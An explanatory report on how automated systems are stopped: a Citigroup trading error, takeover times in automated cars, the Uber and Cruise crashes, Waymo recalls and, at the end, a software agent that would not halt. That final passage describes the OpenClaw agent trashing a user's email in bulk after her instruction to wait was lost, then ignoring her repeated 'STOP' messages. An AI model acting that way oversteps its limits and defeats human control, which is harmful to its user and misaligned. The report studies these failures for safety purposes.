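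| Shares sold before the cancellation | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks rejected any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, but none applied to the basket as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on baskets since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error. The same limit in London would have stopped all 349 orders before any shares were sold.

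The algorithm that executed the orders also limited the damage, because it spread them over the rest of the day. In the 14 minutes before the trader canceled the basket, it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. Even so, within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares was just over 4% below its previous close.

The trader noticed the mistake at 9:07, about ten minutes after the selling began. A risk report showed that the desk had sold $800 million more than it held, and the figure was rising fast. The trader cancelled the orders at 9:10:30, after several attempts. About three quarters of the time between the start of the selling and the cancellation had passed before the trader noticed the problem. Citigroup lost $48 million on the shares it had already sold.

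Two other teams could have caught the error sooner. The first was a desk covering for the team that normally monitored such orders, which was on leave and had handed over its duties six minutes before the trader's mistake. The covering desk did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While the market was falling, its staff called other trading desks and checked newswires to find out why. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. This team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the cancellation, and followed up four hours later after getting no reply.

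A kill function could not have helped until someone noticed the error. Cancel-on-disconnect would not have triggered because the connection was working. Pre-trade limits could have prevented the sales entirely, but only if they covered the whole basket or compared each order with the stock's normal trading volume.

One of the controls that suspended orders during trading also had an outdated threshold. It tripped when a stock's price moved by 15%. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. At 5%, the control would have stopped more of the sales.

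Citigroup restored the 5% threshold within days and lowered the hard block on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million. It also added a hard block of $4 billion on the whole basket. The basket limit is still about 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so a smaller error could pass. A tighter limit would catch more mistakes but also reject more legitimate trades. The two regulators fined the firm almost £62 million in total.

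Hard blocks can also cause losses if they stop only part of a linked set of trades. In May 2018, according to the PRA, a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a holding from another bank. An exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, back to the exchange. Without the matching sale, the purchase pushed up the closing price. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

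## Handing control back to the driver, 2014 to 2020

A car on a motorway covers about 30 meters every second and has traffic behind it, so it cannot safely stop while people work out what went wrong, as a stock exchange can. Designers of early automated cars therefore relied on disengagement, in which a person took over and kept driving when the software reached its limits or a test driver became uneasy. The person was already in the seat, with a steering wheel and pedals, but the car's safety then depended on how quickly someone who had not been driving could take control.

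### Who has to take over

In 2014 SAE International, an association of automotive engineers, published a scale of driving automation from level 0 (none) to level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). The middle levels differ mainly in who has to act when the automation can't continue:

| Level | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver | The driver, immediately and perhaps without warning |
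| 3 | The car | The driver, after a request from the car |
| 4 | The car | The car itself, within the conditions it is designed for |

Handovers are most demanding at Level 3, where the driver may read or watch a film but must be able to resume driving at short notice.

Test cars don't fit the scale neatly. A company may be developing a car that needs no driver, but until the software is good enough, the person in the driver's seat has the duties of a level 2 driver and must watch the road constantly.

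### How long a takeover takes

Take-over time runs from the car's request, or from an event such as a vehicle stopping ahead, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. In that time the driver has to notice the signal, understand the situation, choose a response and move their hands and feet to the controls.

Most early experiments tested emergencies. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton studied routine handovers, such as a planned exit from a highway. According to the engineering magazine Eureka, 26 people aged 20 to 52 drove a simulator at 70 mph, with and without a distracting task. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, enough time for the car to travel about 60 to 800 meters.

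The slowest drivers faced no danger and might have reacted faster to a truck across the lane. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments, including many emergencies, with 4,556 participants in total. The average take-over time was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels 85 meters. Group averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had seen a 60-second countdown, and drivers generally took longer to take over when they were given more time.

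Zhang and colleagues also compared groups within the same experiment that differed in one respect:

| Difference between the groups | Average change in take-over time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Looking at a task without holding a device | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Having more time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
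| Hearing the request instead of only seeing it | 1.41 seconds faster |

The last figure comes from only a few studies. The effect of holding a device, which adds about 42 meters at 70 mph, is better supported.

The effect of practice suggests that drivers on the road would need more time to take over than the laboratory averages indicate. Participants in an experiment on automated driving expect to have to take over, whereas a car owner might go months without a request. Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. A 2021 review of 36 papers also found shorter takeovers and fewer crashes in simpler experiments without a distracting task.

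Even an accurate average is a poor basis for design, because a car that allows only the average takeover time will give many drivers too little time. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that Eriksson and Stanton wanted designers to consider the whole range of takeover times. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers in the 129 experiments could have been much slower than their group's average, and that the slowest drivers are the ones who crash.

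### Taking the wheel and driving well

Take-over time is measured only up to the driver's first action, so it doesn't show whether that action was a good one. A driver who grabs the wheel after one second and swerves into an occupied lane would still score well.

In an experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers who got less warning reacted faster but drove worse. Those who had been using the automation also did worse than those who had been driving all along. Radlmayr and Bengler also found, across 11 studies, that drivers with more time took over later but better, and they judged anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. After reviewing 17 studies, Walch and colleagues thought ten seconds seemed adequate.

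A car at 70 mph covers about 220 meters in seven seconds and 310 meters in ten. The long-range radar on the test cars Uber used in 2018 reached 180 meters. A car with that radar could not give a distracted driver seven seconds' warning of a stationary obstacle at 70 mph, even if it recognized the obstacle immediately. Handing control to the driver can work for a motorway exit that is on the map, but for many sudden hazards the car has to brake by itself.

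### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

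The car was traveling at about 44 mph when its radar detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, but not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
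| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It therefore kept treating Herzberg as a new object and could not calculate that she was walking steadily into the car's lane. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

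With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and only hard braking could have prevented a collision. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before responding, a delay it called "action suppression". During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator also had a chance to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

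Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. Needless braking can be dangerous because the car behind may not stop in time. Of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car, although these may not all have followed sudden braking. The delay reduced needless stops but also slowed the car's response to real dangers, and Uber relied on the operator to compensate for the slower response.

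After the one-second delay, the software would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe, even though a pedestrian is much more likely to survive a slower one. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond. The software had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it took 4.4 seconds to recognize the danger and then waited one more second before acting.

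The Volvo also had its own emergency braking. Uber's system switched this off whenever it was in control of the car, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. But Uber did not fully replace the protection it had removed. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognized the emergency. The car would have missed her in 17 of the variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it would have hit her at less than 10 mph, compared with 39 mph in the actual crash.

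### The operator as the last protection

Only the operator was left to intervene, and her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down six seconds before the impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and looked up again about one second before it. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

An attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the Uber crash or reduce its severity, according to the NTSB. In a test under the same street lighting, a police officer driving slowly toward the site could see a pedestrian from 637 feet away. The Uber car took almost ten seconds to cover that distance.

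About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later, close to the average in the experiments. To avoid the crash, however, she had to notice a danger without an alert, after long stretches with nothing to do. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. That night, she spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down, once for 26.5 seconds without a break.

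Uber could have known that its operators were not always watching the road. From April 2017 to February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its ban on phones, even though it rarely checked the video from inside the cars. In the autumn of 2017, it cut the crew of each car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. The second person had been there to record events on a laptop, but their presence also made it harder for the operator to watch television during a drive.

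The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. If such distraction is typical, telling operators to pay attention is a weak protection, and a design that relies on them needs to allow for their lapses.

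Uber changed the software so it kept an object's history after reclassifying it and braked hard to reduce the severity of a crash. The company also made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. At that point the car was about 80 meters away, and moderate braking would have stopped it. But this was Uber's own assessment of a crash its engineers had already studied in detail.

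### California's disengagement reports

Since 2014 California has required companies that test automated cars on its public roads to report disengagements every year. A company must count each time the automated mode ends because the system detects a failure or the test driver has to take control immediately for safety. It does not count times when the driver takes over to park the car at the end of a trip.

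Journalists and companies often used these counts to rank developers by miles driven per disengagement. The Tempe crash, which happened outside California, shows why this ranking is misleading. Under California's definition, the crash would have counted as one disengagement because the operator took the wheel just before impact, the same as a harmless handover after a sensor fault. A company's score could also improve either because its software got better or because an operator was watching television and never intervened.

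The rates also depend on where companies test and what they tell their drivers. Suppose one company tests on quiet suburban streets, has its drivers intervene only when a crash looks likely, and reports one disengagement per 10,000 miles. Another tests in the center of San Francisco, has its drivers intervene at the first doubt, and reports one per 500 miles. The second company tests more cautiously and could easily have the better car. If the public treats the rate as a score, both companies have a reason to discourage their drivers from taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous.

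The disengagement reports are more useful for the causes they describe than for their totals. In its first report, which covered testing up to November 2015, Google listed 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles. The system had detected a failure in 272 of them, and in the other 69 the test driver had taken over for safety. Google replayed those 69 in a simulator and concluded that in 13 of them the car would have touched another object if the driver had not taken over. Figures like these show how often the driver prevented a collision, which a count of disengagements does not. A company's disengagement trend can also be informative if its routes and its instructions to drivers stay the same.

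The requirement applies to testing, so the reports leave out the miles that cars drive in commercial service. In 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing the disengagement counts with reports on specific problems, including system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck.

### A timed request, then an automatic stop

Regulators outside the United States took a different approach to unreliable drivers. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) lets a car ask the driver to take over, but requires the car to stop by itself if the driver doesn't respond. The regulation covers cars that keep themselves in lane without supervision on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists.

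The original version took effect in January 2021 and limited the system to 60 km/h, which restricted it mostly to traffic jams. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h in this mode only if it can change lanes during an automatic stop, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

The car monitors whether the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking and head movement. If it can't confirm this, it warns the driver, and within 15 seconds it must ask the driver to take over. It must also ask when it detects a failure or meets something unexpected, such as roadworks.

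The request then follows a fixed sequence:

1. The car shows a visual signal, adds a sound or a vibration, and switches off any film on its built-in screen. It keeps driving, though it may slow down.
2. After four seconds at the latest, it makes the warning stronger and adds a vibration or a similar physical signal if it hasn't already.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, it begins an automatic stop, no earlier than ten seconds after the request. It turns on the hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 meters per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

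At 130 km/h a car travels 361 meters in ten seconds, and braking at this rate takes another 163 meters. If it doesn't slow down earlier, it stops about 520 meters and 19 seconds after the request. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before reaching it. After a severe failure it may begin the stop immediately.

Walch and colleagues considered ten seconds adequate, and it is longer than almost all the average takeover times in Zhang and colleagues' data. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator took more than 15 seconds longer than that, so under the regulation the car would have stopped before the driver touched the controls.

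Under the regulation, resting a hand on the wheel does not end the request to take over. The driver must either steer, brake or accelerate firmly enough while holding the wheel, or hold it while the car confirms that they are paying attention, for example by checking that they are looking mainly at the road. Meeting either condition doesn't show how well they will drive in the next few seconds.

Several other rules prohibit features of the Uber design. If a collision is imminent, the car must respond without waiting for the driver, braking fully if necessary, even if it can only reduce the impact. Ending the automated mode must not switch off the car's separate emergency braking. After an automatic stop, the car may not move off by itself, as with a factory machine after an emergency stop. The driver has to move it manually and can't use the automated mode again until they have restarted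 the engine.

The timings appear unchanged since 2023. An amendment described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) mainly restricts where cars may change lanes, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a proposal about approval procedures that is due for a vote in March 2027.

An automatic stop prevents an absent driver from causing a crash at speed, but it may leave the car standing in a motorway lane. Robotaxis have nobody in the driver's seat to move them afterwards. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully self-driving cars, including those without a steering wheel or pedals. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the draft regulation will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries and organizations object within six months of July 30, 2026.

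## Driverless cars that must stop by themselves, 2020 to 2026

In October 2020 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, opened a taxi service to the public near Phoenix, Arizona, with nobody in the driver's seat. A car like this can't hand control to a driver when its software fails or can't handle a situation. It has to stop by itself somewhere it can stay until the problem passes or somebody comes to fetch it.

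### The minimal risk condition

A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that an automated car brings itself to when it cannot continue its trip. The car can reach this state in roughly three ways.

The quickest way for a driverless car to stop is to brake in its lane. This needs no lane change, so a car with failing steering or sensors can still do it. On a quiet street other drivers can go around the stopped car, but on a dark freeway one of them may hit it from behind.

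Pulling over gets the car out of traffic, but it takes longer. It also depends on working steering and good sensing of the car's surroundings, because the car moves into space that a cyclist or a parked van may occupy.

The car can also keep driving, perhaps slowly, until it reaches a safer place such as the next exit. This suits mild faults, like a dirty camera, and places where stopping is dangerous, like tunnels and railroad crossings. But if the brakes are failing, every extra minute adds to the risk. Unlike a factory machine, whose designer chooses its stop category in advance, a driverless car has to choose among these options on the road, with whatever equipment still works.

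Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that SAE's standard defines a "minimal risk condition" only as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest available, so a car that stalls in the middle of a junction could arguably qualify. The standard also disclaims any attempt to set safety requirements.

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to the definition of "minimal risk condition". In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that a car that pauses in a busy lane where a human driver would not should arguably count as level 3, the level at which a person must be ready to take over. He adds that the term may soon change to "mitigated risk condition", which would at least not imply that the risk is as low as possible.

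### Keeping a safe stop within reach

A car's main driving software is too complex for engineers to test in every situation, so they can't rely on it to notice its own failure and stop. In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha developed a general answer to this problem, the Simplex architecture. It has three parts:

1. A complex controller does the normal work.
2. A much simpler controller, which engineers can check thoroughly, stands by.
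3. A monitor keeps calculating whether the simple controller could still bring the system to safety from its present state.

The complex controller stays in charge, even if it behaves oddly, as long as the simple controller could still recover the system. When the system gets close to a state where recovery would be impossible, the monitor switches to the simple controller. It can do this without diagnosing the fault, just as a range safety officer can destroy a rocket without knowing what went wrong. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose flight controls had a backup based on those of the older 747.

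For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the simple controller might do nothing except brake. It can prevent a collision only if the clear road ahead is longer than

v × t + v² / 2a

where v is the car's speed, t is the time the switch takes and a is the braking rate. Suppose the switch takes 0.3 seconds and the backup brakes at 5 meters per second squared. At 15 meters per second (34 mph), the car needs 4.5 + 22.5 = 27 meters. If the monitor waits until only 20 meters are left, the car hits the obstacle at about 19 mph. At 30 meters per second it needs 99 meters, almost four times as much. The point of no return therefore moves with the car's speed, and the monitor has to switch before the car reaches it.

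A car stopping on a bend has to steer as well as brake, so it needs a path to follow while it stops. A planning program may calculate a new route several times a second. Each time, it can also calculate a second path that ends in a stop, and let the car take the new route only if such a path exists. If the main computer then fails, a backup computer already has a path to follow. Waymo's first safety report, from 2017, described a backup computer that runs in the background and is designed to bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails.

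These precautions work well against a crashed computer or a controller that steers toward a wall, but they offer little protection when the controller, monitor and backup all make the same error about the surroundings. If none of them detects a person lying on the path to the curb, all three can classify that path as safe.

### What remote staff can and cannot do

Driverless taxi companies also employ people who can help a car from a distance, usually through remote assistance rather than remote driving. The car sends pictures from its cameras and a question, such as whether a lane is closed, and a person answers or suggests a path. According to Waymo's 2024 description of its service, the car's software controls the steering and brakes throughout and can reject a suggestion.

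The main reason for this division of work is delay. If video takes half a second to reach the remote center, a car at 25 mph travels 5.6 meters before anyone there sees what was in front of it. That person must then react, and the command must travel back. Remote staff therefore can't prevent a sudden collision, so the car must brake by itself for a child in the road. They are more useful once the car has stopped, when a few seconds matter less and the question is whether it should move again.

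Help also depends on someone watching the car. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, used contractors in Arizona, some 700 or 800 miles from its cars in San Francisco. They connected to a car when something happened, but did not watch each one continuously.

### The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023

At 9:29 that evening, a pedestrian was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, pieced together what the car did:

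| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane, and the car keeps accelerating |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The car's software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
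| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see it already moving |
| 5.8 | The software reacts to a slipping wheel and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. It was tracking both her and the Nissan, and 4.8 seconds before the car hit her, their predicted paths were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not account for that possibility. After the Nissan hit her, the car tracked her only intermittently.

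The most serious error came after the first stop, when the car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph while pulling out of traffic. Its collision detector had classified the crash as a side impact, and pulling out of traffic may be reasonable after a minor one. Its lidar, which measures distances with laser light, could detect little of the space right next to the car's body, and the software had not reliably tracked the pedestrian in the moments before the crash.

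A camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't identify or track them. Her body resisted the car's movement, which made the left front wheel spin. The spinning triggered a fault mode meant for a car that can't move accurately, and the car slowed to a stop over three seconds. Without this accidental trigger, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

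No hardware or software had broken, according to an engineering report that Cruise commissioned, so a backup controller that acts only after a failure would not have intervened. According to the same report, however, an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would have investigated before driving on.

Koopman's main lesson is that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is known, including anyone underneath it. He thinks a brief wait for remote staff is justified, regardless of public pressure to keep roads clear. In this collision, the car stopped for only a twentieth of a second before setting off again. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, so a ten-second wait would have let them see and hear what had happened before the car moved.

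Another driver may hit a car that waits in a traffic lane. On a street with a 25 mph limit, where the car had already stopped for a crash, that risk was surely smaller than the risk of moving without having identified what it had hit. Factory standards similarly call for caution in restarting a machine.

Koopman suspects that earlier criticism influenced the design. Stranded robotaxis had blocked traffic and obstructed firefighters in San Francisco, and in August 2023 a line of Cruise cars came to a standstill in the city's North Beach district. Bad publicity about stopped cars gives a company a reason to get them moving quickly.

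People were slow to respond too. A bystander, not Cruise, called the emergency services. Responders arrived eight minutes after the crash and had to use the car's communication link to ask the remote staff to keep it still. Cruise initially labeled the crash minor, and more than six hours passed before anyone wrote plainly in its crisis team's chat that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath.

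Cruise also kept the rest of its fleet running. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days after the crash. The DMV says Cruise did not tell it about the dragging. Cruise then recalled 950 cars and cut its workforce by 24%. Koopman drew his account from reports that Cruise paid for, one of them heavily redacted, and he advises readers to assume the reports put the company in the best possible light.

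### When many cars stop at once

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests rose so sharply that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for answers in already jammed streets.

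A small increase in requests can cause long delays if it pushes the total above what the staff can handle. Suppose 20 people each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day 10 arrive each minute and nobody waits long. If a power cut raises this to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait seven and a half minutes. Smith suspects that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests are also poor, which would make the delays worse.

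Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is hard if the software treats every car as a separate case. A database can break a deadlock by aborting one transaction, but a car that aborts its trip in a junction still takes up the same space.

Waymo paused its service and instructed its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in batches. An order to stop immediately would have made things worse. Whether a stopped car is in a safe state depends partly on how many others have stopped nearby, because fifty stopped cars can close a route that ambulances need.

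Afterwards, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively". This is a sensible way to shorten a queue of confirmation requests, since it removes requests that nearly always get the same answer. But the confirmations were there to catch mistakes, so having fewer of them means more of the cars' mistakes will go unchecked.

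The fix also does not help a car that needs an answer but has no connection. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the power cut knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. Waymo blames the backlog, but in an earthquake the cars might lose contact with the staff altogether. Koopman said regulators should now demand proof that companies can handle that case, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

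### Cars that stopped and then moved again

Waymo's cars have also had the opposite fault of setting off too soon. Drivers in the United States must generally wait for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the arm was still out.

Waymo explained the cause in a recall filed with NHTSA, the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo owns its cars and can update them remotely, so a recall doesn't bring them to a garage. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software has a feature that keeps cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. After an update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, it could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car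 on to clear the way.

The Cruise car also started moving again to get out of the way. In both designs, the software prioritized not obstructing traffic over the reason for staying stopped. Waymo's fix reversed that priority for school buses.

The first known case of a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus was on September 22, 2025, and the corrected software reached the last car on November 17. Police issued 12 citations in those eight weeks, and there were no collisions. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had failed, after numerous reports of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations came after the company said it had installed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

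That month Waymo also issued a recall because its cars might not stay stopped for police hand signals. The recall followed a collision in which a car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The car apparently did not treat the last instruction as still in force. Waymo had finished updating the fleet on November 6, two weeks before it announced the recall.

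A factory emergency stop avoids this kind of error because it stays in force until a person resets it. A driverless car can't wait for a person at every junction, but its software could hold each stop until it detects that the reason has ended. The car would stay stopped until the bus folded its stop arm or the officer waved it on, even if it lost sight of the officer. But it could then wait for a signal that never comes, for example because the officer has left. After a set time it would have to ask remote staff, and during a power cut its request would join the same long queue.

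### Closed freeway lanes and California's ban

Cones, signs and police cars show drivers that a road is closed, but they send no signal to a car's software. A driverless car that doesn't recognize them keeps going. Waymo has repeatedly had this problem on freeways.

In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognize the construction zone or had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, began updating the software in mid-June and began resuming freeway trips on June 25. It also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

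The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) gives November 5 as the date when three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101. The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow or hold back all the vehicles behind them. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

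Starting November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV called their freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will stay until the company corrects the problems. The restriction was narrower than the one the DMV had imposed on Cruise, because Waymo's cars could still drive on city streets.

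Waymo filed five recalls in the year to November 2026 over cars that did not stop, did not stay stopped or drove where they should not have:

| Recall filed | Cars | Fault | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Moved off while a school bus was still showing its stop signals | New software |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for flood water on faster roads but might not stop | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
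| July 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones | Limits on freeway driving, then new software |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove in closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Might not stay stopped for police hand signals | New software |

Limits on where the cars may drive took effect much faster than new software. The flood recall began on April 20, when an empty car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed. That same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A company can impose such limits before engineers find the fault, but they reduce the danger only if the company can predict where it will arise. That is easier when the danger is on freeways than when it involves a police officer directing traffic.

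Despite these faults, Waymo's safety record is strong by its own account. Rivers cites the company's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents. If the figure is even roughly right, replacing these cars with human drivers would probably cause more injuries than it prevented. But an average over all driving gives little information about rare situations, such as a lane full of road workers, and a crash figure doesn't count an ambulance stuck behind a stalled car. A ban limited to freeways fits that record better than a ban on all driving would have.

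### Rules for cars without a driver

Unlike UN Regulation No. 157, the UN's 2026 draft regulation for fully self-driving cars does not assume that the car can ask a driver to take over. It relies heavily on a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough. Manufacturers must also have a system for managing safety and monitor their cars after they go into service. This approach lets manufacturers choose how a car stops and leaves regulators to judge whether the choice is good enough.

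In the Waymo cases, the US federal government acted mostly after the event, through recalls and investigations. A federal advisory committee recommended in late 2024 that transport planners prepare "break-the-glass plans" for emergencies, but the committee has since been disbanded, according to Smith. He and the law professor Matt Wansley have called for plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and roads blocked by the cars. They want local officials involved because these officials often know the problems best and have little power over the companies.

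California went further on April 28, 2026, when it approved a broad revision of its rules for automated vehicles. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the revision as tightening safety requirements and enforcement while also opening the state to heavy driverless trucks. Stopping in a lane is worse for a truck than for a car, because a truck takes longer to stop and blocks more of the road.

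A separate state law, Assembly Bill 1777 of 2024, lets emergency officials order whole fleets out of an area from July 2026. Within two minutes of receiving an official's electronic message, a company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. This could keep robotaxis from getting in the way at a fire. It would help less with cars that are already stuck, or that have lost their connection because the cell towers have no power.

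## Stopping a software agent in the middle of a task, 2023 to 2026

A software agent can receive the word "stop" and still carry on. The harness, the program that runs the language model in a loop, may recognize the word as a command and end the loop, or it may pass the word to the model as more text to read, in which case the agent may continue. Developers began running language models in such loops in 2023. By early 2026 people were connecting these agents to their own email accounts, where the difference started to matter.

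### The OpenClaw inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, connected it to her inbox. In her own account, quoted in Willison (2026), she asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox.

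Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the older parts with a summary. Her instruction to wait was lost during compaction, and the agent began running commands to move old emails to the trash in bulk.

Yue's screenshot shows her asking the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she typed "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept going. She wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

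Retellings differ slightly from this account. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which relies on a single press report, says the agent attempted to delete emails, whereas Yue wrote that she watched it "speedrun deleting your inbox". The database also says that she terminated the agent at the Mac mini, which her post only implies. ForkLog refers to "ignored stop commands" and reports that Yue later called the episode "a rookie mistake".

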